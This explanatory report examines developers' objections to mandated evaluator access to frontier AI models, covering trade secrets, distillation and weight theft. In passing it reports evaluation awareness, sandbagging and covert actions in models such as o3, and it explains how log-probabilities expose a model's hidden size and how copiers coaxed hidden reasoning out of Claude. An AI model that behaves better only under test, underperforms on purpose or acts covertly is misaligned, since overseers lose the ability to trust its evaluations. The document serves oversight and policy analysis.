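# Trade secret and security objections to mandated access to frontier AI models

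## What is mandated access, and what do developers object to?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The handful of companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, test their own models for dangers, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a network, or deceiving the people supervising them. Mandated access is access to such a model, or to information about it, that the law requires a developer to give outsiders so that people without a stake in the product can check the results.

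The European Union and some American states have begun to legislate on how developers assess frontier AI models, but in 2026 most outside access still depends on voluntary agreements. Most of the evidence in the debate over mandated access therefore comes from voluntary access. Developers object that outsiders could take, or let others take, the company's unpublished methods, enough of a model's outputs to train a copy, or the model itself. They seldom object to outside testing itself.

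### The parts of a model

A frontier model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful text. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model without the developer and can alter it, for instance by training away its refusals. Outside evaluators seldom need a copy of the weights, but some want access to the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer, and its gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would change the result. A developer can supply both through a controlled interface while keeping the weights on its own servers.

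The weights result from the developer's proprietary methods, including which data it chose and in what proportions, how it generated artificial training data, and how much computing power it used and for what. A rival would like to know all of this. An evaluator needs to know less, but checking a developer's claim that it filtered dangerous virology out of the training data, for example, requires seeing some details of the filter.

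Customers see the model's outputs. Current models usually write a reasoning trace before they answer, but developers often hide this intermediate text from customers. At each step, the model also gives every possible next word or word-piece a raw score, called a logit. These scores can be converted into log-probabilities, which are probabilities on a logarithmic scale.

Access can also cover a company's internal safety records, which are not part of the model. These include test results, transcripts of staff trying to break the safeguards, lists of known weaknesses, and the thresholds at which a filter blocks a request. An outsider may learn more from these records than from the model. For example, the research organisation Transluce is spending six weeks on site at OpenAI reviewing the company's internal tests for deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment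 Pilot with OpenAI*.

### Three levels of access

Evaluators call their access black-box if they see only inputs and outputs, grey-box if they see some internals or get extra controls, and white-box if they can see or change the full internals. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) turned these categories into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which also take account of what the developer tells the evaluator. Each level includes everything in the one above it in this table.

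| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the developer tells the evaluator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AL1, black-box | Question early and final versions, including ones without refusals; read reasoning traces; switch safety filters on and off | Topics missing from the training data, the model's standing instructions, brief statements about internal test results |
| AL2, grey-box | Train the model further on the evaluator's own data; see log-probabilities; change how the model picks words | Tool configurations and settings, a detailed account of internal test methods |
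| AL3, white-box | See and change activations; use gradients and logits; train toward any objective; test the filters separately | Make-up of the datasets, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |

Even AL1 goes well beyond an ordinary subscription. It permits tests like the one described in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). In that test, subject-matter experts used a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, however harmful, to work through biological scenarios they devised, and scored how much practical help they got. The ordinary product would have refused many of their questions, so they would have learned about its refusals rather than what the model knows.

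AL2 helps evaluators measure rare behaviour. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in ten thousand tries, an evaluator who asks a thousand times has about a nine in ten chance of never seeing it. With AL2, the evaluator can calculate the chance of that exact wording directly by adding up its tokens' log-probabilities. The right to train the model further lets evaluators test whether the developer's safety training removed a dangerous skill. If a short course of extra training brings the skill back, the safety training had only hidden it.

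At AL3, an evaluator can train a small detector on the model's activations to look for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model, but they worked from public information, and private arrangements may have gone further.

Evaluators would have at least 20 business days under AL1 and AL2, and longer under AL3, whereas the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues matched their levels to the three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code does not settle what "appropriate" means in practice, and the matching is their own interpretation.

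### Why evaluators ask for more than customers get

Part of the reason is that filters and usage limits stand between a customer and the model, so a test through the commercial product measures the filters too. A harder problem that has emerged since is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use and behave differently in each. If a model behaves better under test, a clean result from black-box questioning is weaker evidence than it appears. Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deception by AI models and tests them for the leading developers, made this case in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026).

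The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the reasoning traces of OpenAI's model o3. When the researchers removed passages in which the model speculated that it was being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, starting from a different baseline, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Nobody can run this experiment through an ordinary customer interface, because it offers no way to edit the trace.

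Reading the trace has limits too. Anthropic examined the internals of its model Mythos Preview and found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model wrote down its suspicion in only 0.8%. Apollo Research concludes from this that outsiders need activations, and that by default they should get whatever kinds of access the company's own testers had. But Anthropic's staff made the measurement themselves, so it shows that internals reveal things the text does not, without showing that outsiders must repeat the work. That depends on how far one trusts the developer to do it and report it, and Apollo Research, whose business is outside testing, has an interest in the answer. Still, the technical half of Apollo's argument looks sound to me, because a tester who sees only text will miss some of what is there.

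Timing is another reason evaluators want more access. Until recently, they often got the finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a misaligned model could do harm inside the company long before then, and that much depends on procedures, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every internal use. Evaluators therefore ask to be embedded, working on the developer's premises or inside its systems.

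### Who is asking

Developers' objections are stronger against some outsiders than others. A regulator can compel answers where a statute gives it the power, and it can read full reports that the public never sees. Government bodies also test models by agreement. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have let the British and American government AI institutes probe several versions of their safety filters and have told them about filter design and known weaknesses.

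A hired evaluator works under contract. OpenAI's outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company offers them payment that does not depend on the result. An accredited evaluator would be a hired evaluator whose competence and independence a public or professional body had certified. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed such an accreditation programme, with private auditors doing the work and governments supervising them. They doubt that most governments can recruit enough specialists or keep pace with the technology, and they would rather not place all oversight in one body.

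Independent researchers have no contract with the developer and choose their own questions. They usually get the same access as any customer, and they risk a legal claim if they break the terms of service. The access they need depends on the question. The US telecommunications agency NTIA, in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), observed that inputs and outputs may be enough to show unlawful discrimination. Several respondents to its consultation thought assessing malicious use required far more. One wanted auditors to have everything a thief would have after stealing the model, and pointed to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which places a team inside each major bank in the city. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires very large online platforms to open data to researchers, though that law concerns platforms and search engines.

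Developers and outside evaluators still usually negotiate access to frontier models. At the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that participation was voluntary, that most evaluators had only public access, and that deeper access came through one-off contracts whose terms outsiders rarely saw. Access expanded in autumn 2026, still largely through voluntary agreements. In September, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture and acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. In October, it began giving "employee-like" access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six people, with company equipment and a workspace.

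OpenAI followed in November with a pilot for four organisations, described in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it is sending six people for four months under "scoped rules of access". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR judged the pilot much more restrictive in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

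### Seeing and publishing

Much of the dispute is about the difference between confidential access and public disclosure, which the word "access" obscures. An evaluator with confidential access sees protected material but does not share it, while public disclosure makes the material, or findings that reveal it, available to everyone, including rivals. A developer can accept confidential access and refuse public disclosure, and this is roughly the leading companies' current position. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore shows the material to evaluators and has them publish reasoned conclusions. Brundage and colleagues note that financial auditors do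 something similar with company accounts.

METR's first report under the arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely state its top-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know roughly where evidence is missing but cannot check the reasoning that relies on it.

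Contracts differ in how much they restrict what evaluators can publish. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 required evaluators to get the company's written approval before publishing, and defined confidential information to include the outputs of unreleased models and the evaluator's own work on them. More than 100 researchers and organisation leaders demanded full editorial control for evaluators in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum.

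### The three objections

Developers fear that evaluators will learn how the company builds its models and that this knowledge will reach competitors, through published reports or through the evaluators themselves. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI worried that staff of embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. The parties discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The objection applies even when evaluators act in good faith, because an evaluator who reviews several companies picks up know-how that is hard to unlearn. Withholding sensitive information from evaluators is also hard because, as one person told Reuters, what a developer considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with what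 an evaluator needs to judge the risk.

**Distillation** means training one model on a large number of another model's answers. The new model acquires some of the original's abilities without the cost of developing them, and developers regard this as copying their product from the outside. They worry most about reasoning traces, which are better training material because they show the steps to an answer as well as the answer. The objection therefore applies even to AL1, the shallowest level of access, because it includes the traces that developers hide from customers.

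**Theft of weights by states.** A company can't recover stolen weights, and the thief can remove the model's safeguards. The feared thief is usually a foreign intelligence service, which has more patience and money than a commercial spy. Each outsider with an account, a laptop or a desk in the building gives it one more person to target. White-box access adds a technical concern. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which people with access to activations or gradients could reconstruct parts of a model, potentially even its weights, without receiving the file. Attackers have already targeted at least one evaluator. METR (2026) reported that in March 2026 someone stole a key to its account for using public models and ran up a substantial bill. In May, attackers probed its public-facing systems and tried, without success, to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake.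 METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive either time and treated both incidents as near-misses.

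## Could evaluators carry a developer's methods to its rivals?

Evaluators could do this if their access covers how the company trains its models. Most access so far has not, so evaluators have had few of these secrets to leak. The objection is much stronger against embedded evaluators, who may work alongside the people inventing the methods, than against evaluators who only send questions to a finished model.

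### What the methods are, and why a short description can be valuable

A training recipe includes a developer's choices about data, the order of the training stages, and the many settings that keep a large run from failing. Companies also build environments for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. An environment is a practice task with a way to score the result, such as broken software and a check on whether the model fixed it. Efficiency techniques produce the same model with fewer chips or in less time.

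Many of these methods are expensive to find but easy to write down. A company may run hundreds of experiments to find one change to its training procedure that saves a tenth of the computing power, and the change may take only a few lines. Failed experiments are valuable too, because a rival who knows about them can skip them. Limits on copying and network traffic can protect a model's weights, which are a huge file that nobody can memorise, but they do little to protect a method that someone can remember.

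In early 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a Council on Foreign Relations event that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He was asking the US government for more help against Chinese industrial espionage, so he had a reason to choose a vivid number, and he didn't explain where it came from.

Another estimate he gave that evening makes the number plausible. He said the cost of producing a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year because developers kept finding better algorithms. At that rate, one month of progress cuts the cost by about 11%, so a method that provides a month of progress would save about $110 million on a $1 billion training run.

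At the same rate, secrets lose their value quickly. If a model costs $1 billion to train today, an equally good one should cost about $250 million in a year, whether or not anyone leaks anything. Rivals also develop similar methods on their own. Amodei told the audience that reasoning models, then new, had come first from OpenAI, and that Anthropic had since made its own advances. He also said that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had matched the kind of engineering innovations that American companies produce. A leaked method therefore probably saves a rival some months rather than giving it something it could never have had. Those months can still matter a lot when companies compete to release the best model, but a developer needs to keep most methods secret only for a limited time.

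### What evaluators would learn at each level of access

At each access level that Charnock and colleagues defined, an evaluator would learn about the developer's methods mostly from what the developer tells them, and much less from the model.

At AL1, the evaluator learns which topics and sources are missing from the training data, which sensitive topics the developer kept, and which subjects its later training covered. A rival could guess much of this. The evaluator may also question checkpoints, versions of the model saved during training, and could see roughly when an ability appeared. The reasoning traces available at this level are more useful for distillation than for working out the training recipe.

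At AL2, the developer adds numbers, such as the share of the training data that covers subjects with both peaceful and harmful uses, and an estimate of how much of that material got past its filters. It also explains the design of its safety filters. A rival might learn something about filtering, but an attacker trying to get around the filters would gain more.

The big change comes at AL3, where the developer would give a detailed breakdown of its datasets, including the split between real and artificial data, the contractors who supplied human-made data, the rules for including, excluding and de-duplicating material, and how it generated the artificial data. Evaluators might also search the datasets under supervision. This is much of the data half of a training recipe, and Charnock and colleagues accept that competitors could replicate the methods if the information got out. The developer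 would also describe its agent scaffolding, the software that prompts a model, gives it tools and runs it in a loop.

Even so, AL3 leaves out much of what Amodei was talking about. The scheme covers training data, deployment settings, internal test results and safety measures, but not the training code, the reinforcement learning environments or the techniques that save computing power. An evaluator could study every activation in a finished model without learning how the developer trained it so cheaply.

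At each access level, a law could also separate access to the model from information about its development. An evaluator looking for sandbagging has little use for the developer's method for generating synthetic data, and one checking a virology filter may not need the model's activations.

Embedded evaluators are hard to place in the scheme. Someone with an employee's accounts may be able to read internal messages, planning documents and code, where a secret only a few lines long would be found. How much of this they need to see depends on the question they are trying to answer. METR's evidence about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research is partly evidence about how Anthropic does research, which probably explains many of the redactions in its report. An evaluator checking whether the company monitors every internal use of a model would need to see far less about training.

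### How a model's scores give away its size

An evaluator might also extract a secret that the developer never handed over. Charnock and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Carlini and colleagues used simple linear algebra on the log-probabilities a model returned to work out details of its internal design, including its hidden size.

As a language model computes, it holds a list of numbers for each position in the text. The length of that list is the hidden size, *d*. At the last step, the model turns the list into one logit for every entry in its vocabulary, which may have 100,000 entries. It does so by multiplying the list by a fixed table of weights with one row per vocabulary entry and *d* columns. If *h* is the list and *W* is the table, the logits are

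*z* = *W h*

The list *h* changes with every prompt, but *W* stays the same, so every set of logits is a mixture of the same *d* columns of *W*. Each set has 100,000 entries but can vary in only *d* independent directions.

Suppose a model had a vocabulary of three words and a hidden size of two. Each set of logits would be a point in three-dimensional space, but all the points would lie on one plane. Someone could identify that plane from two points in different directions from the origin. After seeing that later points also fell on it, they could conclude that the hidden size was two without seeing inside the model.

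The procedure for a full-sized model is the same. The evaluator sends more prompts than the hidden size could plausibly be and records all the logits for each prompt as a row of a table. The number of independent rows is the hidden size. If the hidden size is 4,096 and the evaluator has collected 5,000 rows, 904 of them can be calculated from the others. Rounding makes an exact count unreliable, so in practice the evaluator measures how much of the variation each direction carries, orders the directions from largest to smallest, and looks for the point where the variation drops to almost nothing. Log-probabilities work nearly as well as logits because the model calculates them by subtracting the same number from every logit for a prompt, which adds at most one direction.

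The rows also reveal something about *W*, because they lie in the space its columns span. They don't determine *W* exactly, since multiplying *W* by an invertible *d*-by-*d* matrix and applying the inverse to *h* gives identical logits. An attacker would therefore learn the last layer up to an unknown change of coordinates, and little about the layers before it.

Disclosing a model's hidden size to a rival would be a real but modest leak. The rival would learn how wide the model is, which would help it estimate the model's total size and running cost. It would not learn how many layers the model has, what data the developer used or how the training went.

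It is also a poor example of evaluators carrying know-how to rivals, since nobody would do this calculation by accident. Ordinary testing does not require full sets of scores. Estimating the chance of a rare answer takes only the log-probabilities of its words, so the developer can return those and withhold the scores for the rest of the vocabulary. Rebuilding the full sets would then take an enormous number of queries, which the developer could spot in its logs.

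### How secrets have left AI companies

The case against the Google engineer Linwei Ding is the most fully tested because it went to a jury. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (2026), Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's custom AI chips, its networking cards, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training large models. During this period Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, then began founding his own company. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He downloaded the files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned in December 2023.

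The jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government, but the theft convictions stood (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The court sentenced him to one year in prison minus a day and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

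Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". That is hardly reassuring, because the engineer still used an employee's access to copy files for about eleven months.

Apple's suit against OpenAI is the largest current dispute over staff who move between technology companies, though it concerns consumer hardware rather than model training. Apple sued in July 2026, accusing OpenAI, its hardware chief and a former iPhone engineer of conspiring to extract information about product design, manufacturing and suppliers from former Apple employees. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, according to The Information's *How an Apple iCloud Policy Fueled Employee Leaks Ahead of OpenAI Suit* (2026), and Apple alleges that some opened its confidential documents after they had left.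 In August, Apple added at least 11 people to those it suspects of keeping or using its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*.

No court has yet decided whether OpenAI is liable. At a hearing in October, the judge said he was "highly likely" to bar former employees from using Apple's information, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). But he called Apple's request to inspect every device and repository holding its secrets a "huge ask".

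OpenAI denies the allegations and says that Apple is trying to stop people from leaving. It also accused an employee who returned to Apple of sending more than a hundred confidential OpenAI files to personal accounts. Apple says it found no evidence of this. OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed information and to have the devices of 14 employees copied for examination (Levytam, *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets*, 2026). Late in October the judge ordered OpenAI to hand over more information about its employees' devices and its recruitment (AppleInsider, *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information*, 2026).

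Elon Musk's company xAI did worse with a similar claim, accusing OpenAI of stealing its secrets through former xAI staff, including the engineer Xuechen Li. A federal judge dismissed the case in June 2026, finding that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take anything, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). xAI had already rewritten its complaint once, and the judge did not let it try again, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. The ruling leaves open whether any information left xAI. The company could not plausibly allege that OpenAI had knowingly received or used its information, which is often the hardest part of such a case.

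Contractors are the closest comparison to evaluators, because they too are outsiders who hold a company's credentials. The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts a reported breach in April 2026, when an unauthorised group used Anthropic's unreleased model Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. Using a model is very different from learning how the company trained it, so this breach is more relevant to security than to methods.

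Companies have also exposed their own secrets by mistake. The same essay reports that in March 2026 a badly configured publishing system at Anthropic leaked information about Mythos Preview, and that later that month Anthropic exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. Claude Code is agent scaffolding, which Charnock and colleagues would have developers describe only to evaluators with the deepest access. The essay also reports that in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. Staff discuss methods in such systems, so an evaluator with a login could see a lot that has nothing to do with the evaluation.

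### What a record without evaluators can prove

None of these cases involves an external evaluator. Outside attackers caused the two near-misses at METR in 2026. Charnock and colleagues call a leak by a third party unlikely, but they base this on safeguards that other industries use, such as temporary accounts and on-site escorts, not on a count of past evaluations.

Developers can reasonably answer that this proves little, because few evaluators have had access to anything worth leaking, such as a training recipe. The record from before the embedded arrangements of autumn 2026 is mostly evidence about evaluators with limited access.

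The new arrangements will not settle the question soon either. Anthropic and OpenAI announced six of them that autumn, counting Accenture, METR and the four organisations in OpenAI's pilot. Even if the true chance of a leak were as high as 39% per arrangement, all six would still end without one about one time in twenty. The real chance is surely far lower, but six arrangements without a leak would not be enough to show that.

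Some leaks would also go undetected. If an evaluator remembered a method and mentioned it to someone at another company, no log would record it, and the rival's use of it would look like independent invention. Even a company that suspects particular people, as xAI did, can fail to connect them to anything a rival did.

But the same uncertainty applies to employees, and developers accept it. A researcher who joins a competitor knows more than an evaluator would, often because they invented the method, and the competitor is paying for their expertise. METR has six people inside Anthropic, a small addition to the number who could take methods to a rival through ordinary staff turnover at a large AI company. Evaluators also have a strong reason to be careful, because their work depends on every developer trusting them, and one proven leak could end that work.

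Evaluators pose one risk that departing employees don't. A departing employee's knowledge of the company's methods loses value as the field improves. An evaluator who returns for each new model can learn the latest methods each time, and may be working for a competitor in the same month. Knowing that one company's approach worked can also shape the questions the evaluator asks at the next. Developers therefore have more reason to restrict simultaneous work inside rival companies than any other part of the arrangement, but the case for restricting it is much weaker when the evaluator sees only the model's answers.

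## Could evaluator access be used to copy a model by distillation?

A dishonest evaluator could use its access to copy a model by distillation, because evaluations produce the same kind of transcripts that copiers collect. But rivals have already taken millions of answers through ordinary customer accounts, so the added risk from evaluators comes mainly from what they can see that customers can't.

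### How distillation works

The copier collects a large set of questions, sends them to the stronger model (the teacher) and stores the answers. It then trains a weaker model (the student) to give those answers to the same questions. The think tank CNAS (2026) points out that the copier can target particular skills by choosing what to ask and how often.

If the copier has only the teacher's text, it trains the student to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible for each answer:

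loss = −[log *q*(*y*₁) + log *q*(*y*₂) + … + log *q*(*y*ₙ)]

Here *y*₁ to *y*ₙ are the tokens (words or word-pieces) of the teacher's answer, and *q*(*y*ₜ) is the probability the student gives to token *t* after reading the question and all earlier tokens. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss, which would be zero if the student gave every token a probability of 1. *m1* (2025) used this objective to teach a small model to imitate written medical reasoning, and the training took minutes on eight processors.

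A copier who also has the teacher's logits can do better. It first turns the logits *z* at each position into probabilities,

*p*(*v*) = exp(*z*ᵥ) / Σᵤ exp(*z*ᵤ)

and then trains the student to match the whole set:

loss = −Σₜ Σᵥ *p*ₜ(*v*) log *q*ₜ(*v*)

The inner sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary, and the outer sum over every position *t* in the answer.

Suppose that at one position the teacher gives "so" a probability of 0.7, "hence" 0.2 and "thus" 0.1, while the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the teacher writes "so", the text-only loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69, and the student learns only that "so" should be more likely. The loss over all three words is about 0.89, and it falls to its minimum of about 0.80 when the student matches the teacher's probabilities exactly. If the copier sampled the teacher's text at that position many times, the average text-only loss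 would approach the full loss. A copier with access to logits can therefore get the same result with far fewer queries. This gives developers a reason to withhold full sets of scores, apart from what those scores reveal about the model's size.

### Why copiers want the reasoning

The answer to a hard problem can be very short. Every answer on the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a student model trained only on the answers has almost nothing to imitate. A reasoning trace for the same problem can run to thousands of tokens, and the student model learns from each of them.

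The best-known demonstration is *s1*, by Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025). They collected reasoning traces and answers from a Google Gemini model for about 59,000 questions, then chose 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well formatted. They trained an open model with 32 billion weights on those 1,000 examples, which took 26 minutes on 16 processors. The training raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 8 problems out of 30 to 15. It scored 17 when the researchers also made it keep reasoning past the point where it would have stopped. The Gemini model scored 18.

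Nearly half of the 1,000 example answers were wrong, according to the researchers' automatic grader, so the student must have benefited from the way the teacher worked through problems. It probably knew most of the mathematics already and learned to work for longer and check its work. The experiment is much weaker evidence that 1,000 traces could teach a skill to a student that lacks the underlying knowledge.

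Reasoning matters in longer tasks too. *CoT-Proxy* (2026) trained a student model on another model's attempts to fix software bugs. The student solved 21.7% of a standard set of bugs when it could reason before acting, and 5.1% with its reasoning switched off.

### Anthropic's accusation

The most detailed public account of large-scale copying is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

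| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading answers for reinforcement learning; harmless-sounding replacements for politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents that use tools and computers; coding; computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents; tool use |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it said the three companies got around this through resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place.

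Anthropic based the attribution on IP addresses, request metadata, and reports from other companies that had seen the same behaviour. Anthropic said it traced the DeepSeek accounts, which shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic, to specific researchers. The metadata of Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's campaign matched its published product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

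Copiers also tried to obtain the reasoning that Anthropic hides. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. Moonshot later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's actual reasoning traces.

Anthropic described this evidence without publishing the underlying records, so outsiders had to take its "high confidence" largely on trust. In September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in a joint advisory. They named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused, and said that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". Their advisory makes Anthropic's account much more credible, although the agencies share its interest in keeping American developers ahead.

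The accused companies have said little in public about the February figures. Fortune's report the next day, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026), included no reply from any of them. In 2025, DeepSeek's researchers had rebutted similar allegations about an earlier model, according to *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026).

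### What counts as illicit

Nobody in this dispute objects to distillation itself. Anthropic and its competitors use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and OpenAI sells tools for it. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, uses the word "adversarial" in its *Issue Brief* (2026) only for distillation that lets malicious actors copy a model's abilities, perhaps without its safety measures.

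The companies have identified a narrower legal wrong. Toner (2026), a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, testified to the US Senate Judiciary Committee that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all found breaches of their terms of service, which she called "a contractual violation".

Others think the industry applies the rule selectively. Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, written by a developer of the open Olmo models, calls the use of closed models for distillation a long-standing grey area. Olmo learned partly from closed models, and xAI distilled from OpenAI's. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Elon Musk about this in court, Musk began his answer by saying that AI companies generally distil. Lichtenberg also reported public scepticism about Anthropic's complaint, partly because the company had paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle authors' claims that it trained on pirated books.

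The size of the benefit is also in dispute. A companion essay, Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, argues that copying can massively improve a skill for which a developer has no training methods of its own, but that most distillation is routine use of a model to clean up existing data. The gains would then be large in some cases and small in others, which is hard to reconcile with the agencies' claim that copying is the core of the Chinese strategy.

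There is little of this difficulty with evaluators, because a researcher who has agreed by contract to use transcripts only for the evaluation clearly breaks that contract by training a model on them. OpenAI's published contract terms already forbid assessors from using confidential material, including the outputs of unreleased models, for anything except their work for the company.

### How much an evaluation would give a copier

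Suppose an evaluator gives a model 2,000 tasks and runs each one 10 times, because the model behaves differently from run to run. That produces 20,000 transcripts, which is 0.125% of the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported, or about as many as 30 of the 24,000 accounts generated on average. But it is 13% of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, and a fifth of the 100,000 queries that Google cited in its own complaint about Gemini, according to Lawfare.

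These percentages are too low if the model works as an agent, because one transcript may then contain dozens of exchanges. The student in *CoT-Proxy* gave an average of 64.5 responses per bug with its reasoning switched off, and fewer with it on. At 64 responses per transcript, the evaluation would produce 1.28 million responses. If Anthropic counted each response as one exchange, they would make up 8% of its total, more than eight times DeepSeek's share.

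On the other hand, the 20,000 transcripts cover only 2,000 different tasks, and a student model learns much less from the tenth attempt at a task than from the first. The choice of transcripts may also matter more than their number. Muennighoff and colleagues gained little by training on all 59,000 of their examples instead of a carefully chosen 1,000, and a random 1,000 did far worse than the chosen set. They selected difficult, varied problems, as evaluators do, and evaluators can usually score the results as well. The best thousand transcripts from a good evaluation could therefore be excellent training material.

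They still wouldn't reproduce a frontier model. Muennighoff and colleagues' student improved mainly at competition mathematics, where it scored 56.7% on a test. A comparable student that DeepSeek trained on 800 times as many examples scored 72.6% on the same test. A small, well-chosen set of traces can improve a student at a narrow skill, but copying broad ability takes far more traces, which is presumably why MiniMax wanted 13 million exchanges.

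A cap on an evaluator's queries would stop it from copying a whole model, but not from transferring one narrow skill to another model. The cap would also have to be high enough for agent evaluations, which legitimately need many queries.

### What evaluators get that customers don't

A rival that wants a model's ordinary answers has little reason to involve an evaluator, because it can buy them, through resellers if necessary. But OpenAI has given outside evaluators several things it does not sell, and some would be more useful for copying a model than others.

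Several organisations have read its models' reasoning traces directly. For a copier, this removes the need to trick the model into revealing them.

Versions without refusals matter most for dangerous skills. Developers block many requests about cyberattacks and biological weapons, which also obstructs distillation. Javaheri and colleagues cite a case in which the filters on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reportedly foiled a rival's attempt to copy its cyber skills. An evaluator testing for dangerous skills has a version with the filters switched off, so the evaluator's transcripts may include full answers and full reasoning on the subjects that are blocked for customers. Developers have the most reason to guard this access, but evaluators can't easily give it up.

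Access to a pre-release model would give a copier a head start. MiniMax's switch to Anthropic's newest model within a day of its release suggests that this head start would have some value. The advantage ends when the developer puts the model on sale, so it lasts longer for models that a developer never releases generally.

Most evaluators don't build competing models, so a dishonest evaluator would need to pass the transcripts to a company that does. Theft from an honest evaluator seems more likely. Whoever stole METR's account key in March 2026 could reach only public models, but a key to an unreleased model with visible reasoning and no filters would have been far more useful to someone trying to copy it.

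Developers know who their evaluators are, an advantage they lack with customers. Distillation is hard to stop because the copier hides among thousands of accounts and each request looks innocent. To detect it, Anthropic looks for many repetitive requests aimed at a few skills. Evaluations produce the same pattern, so a developer has to exempt evaluators from automatic blocking, but it can check their traffic against the agreed test plan.

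Some access arrangements make distillation harder to detect. OpenAI gave certain evaluators "zero-data retention", meaning that the company does not keep their prompts or the model's answers. Evaluators have good reasons to want this, including keeping their test questions out of future training data. But it also means the developer can't later search those records for signs of distillation.

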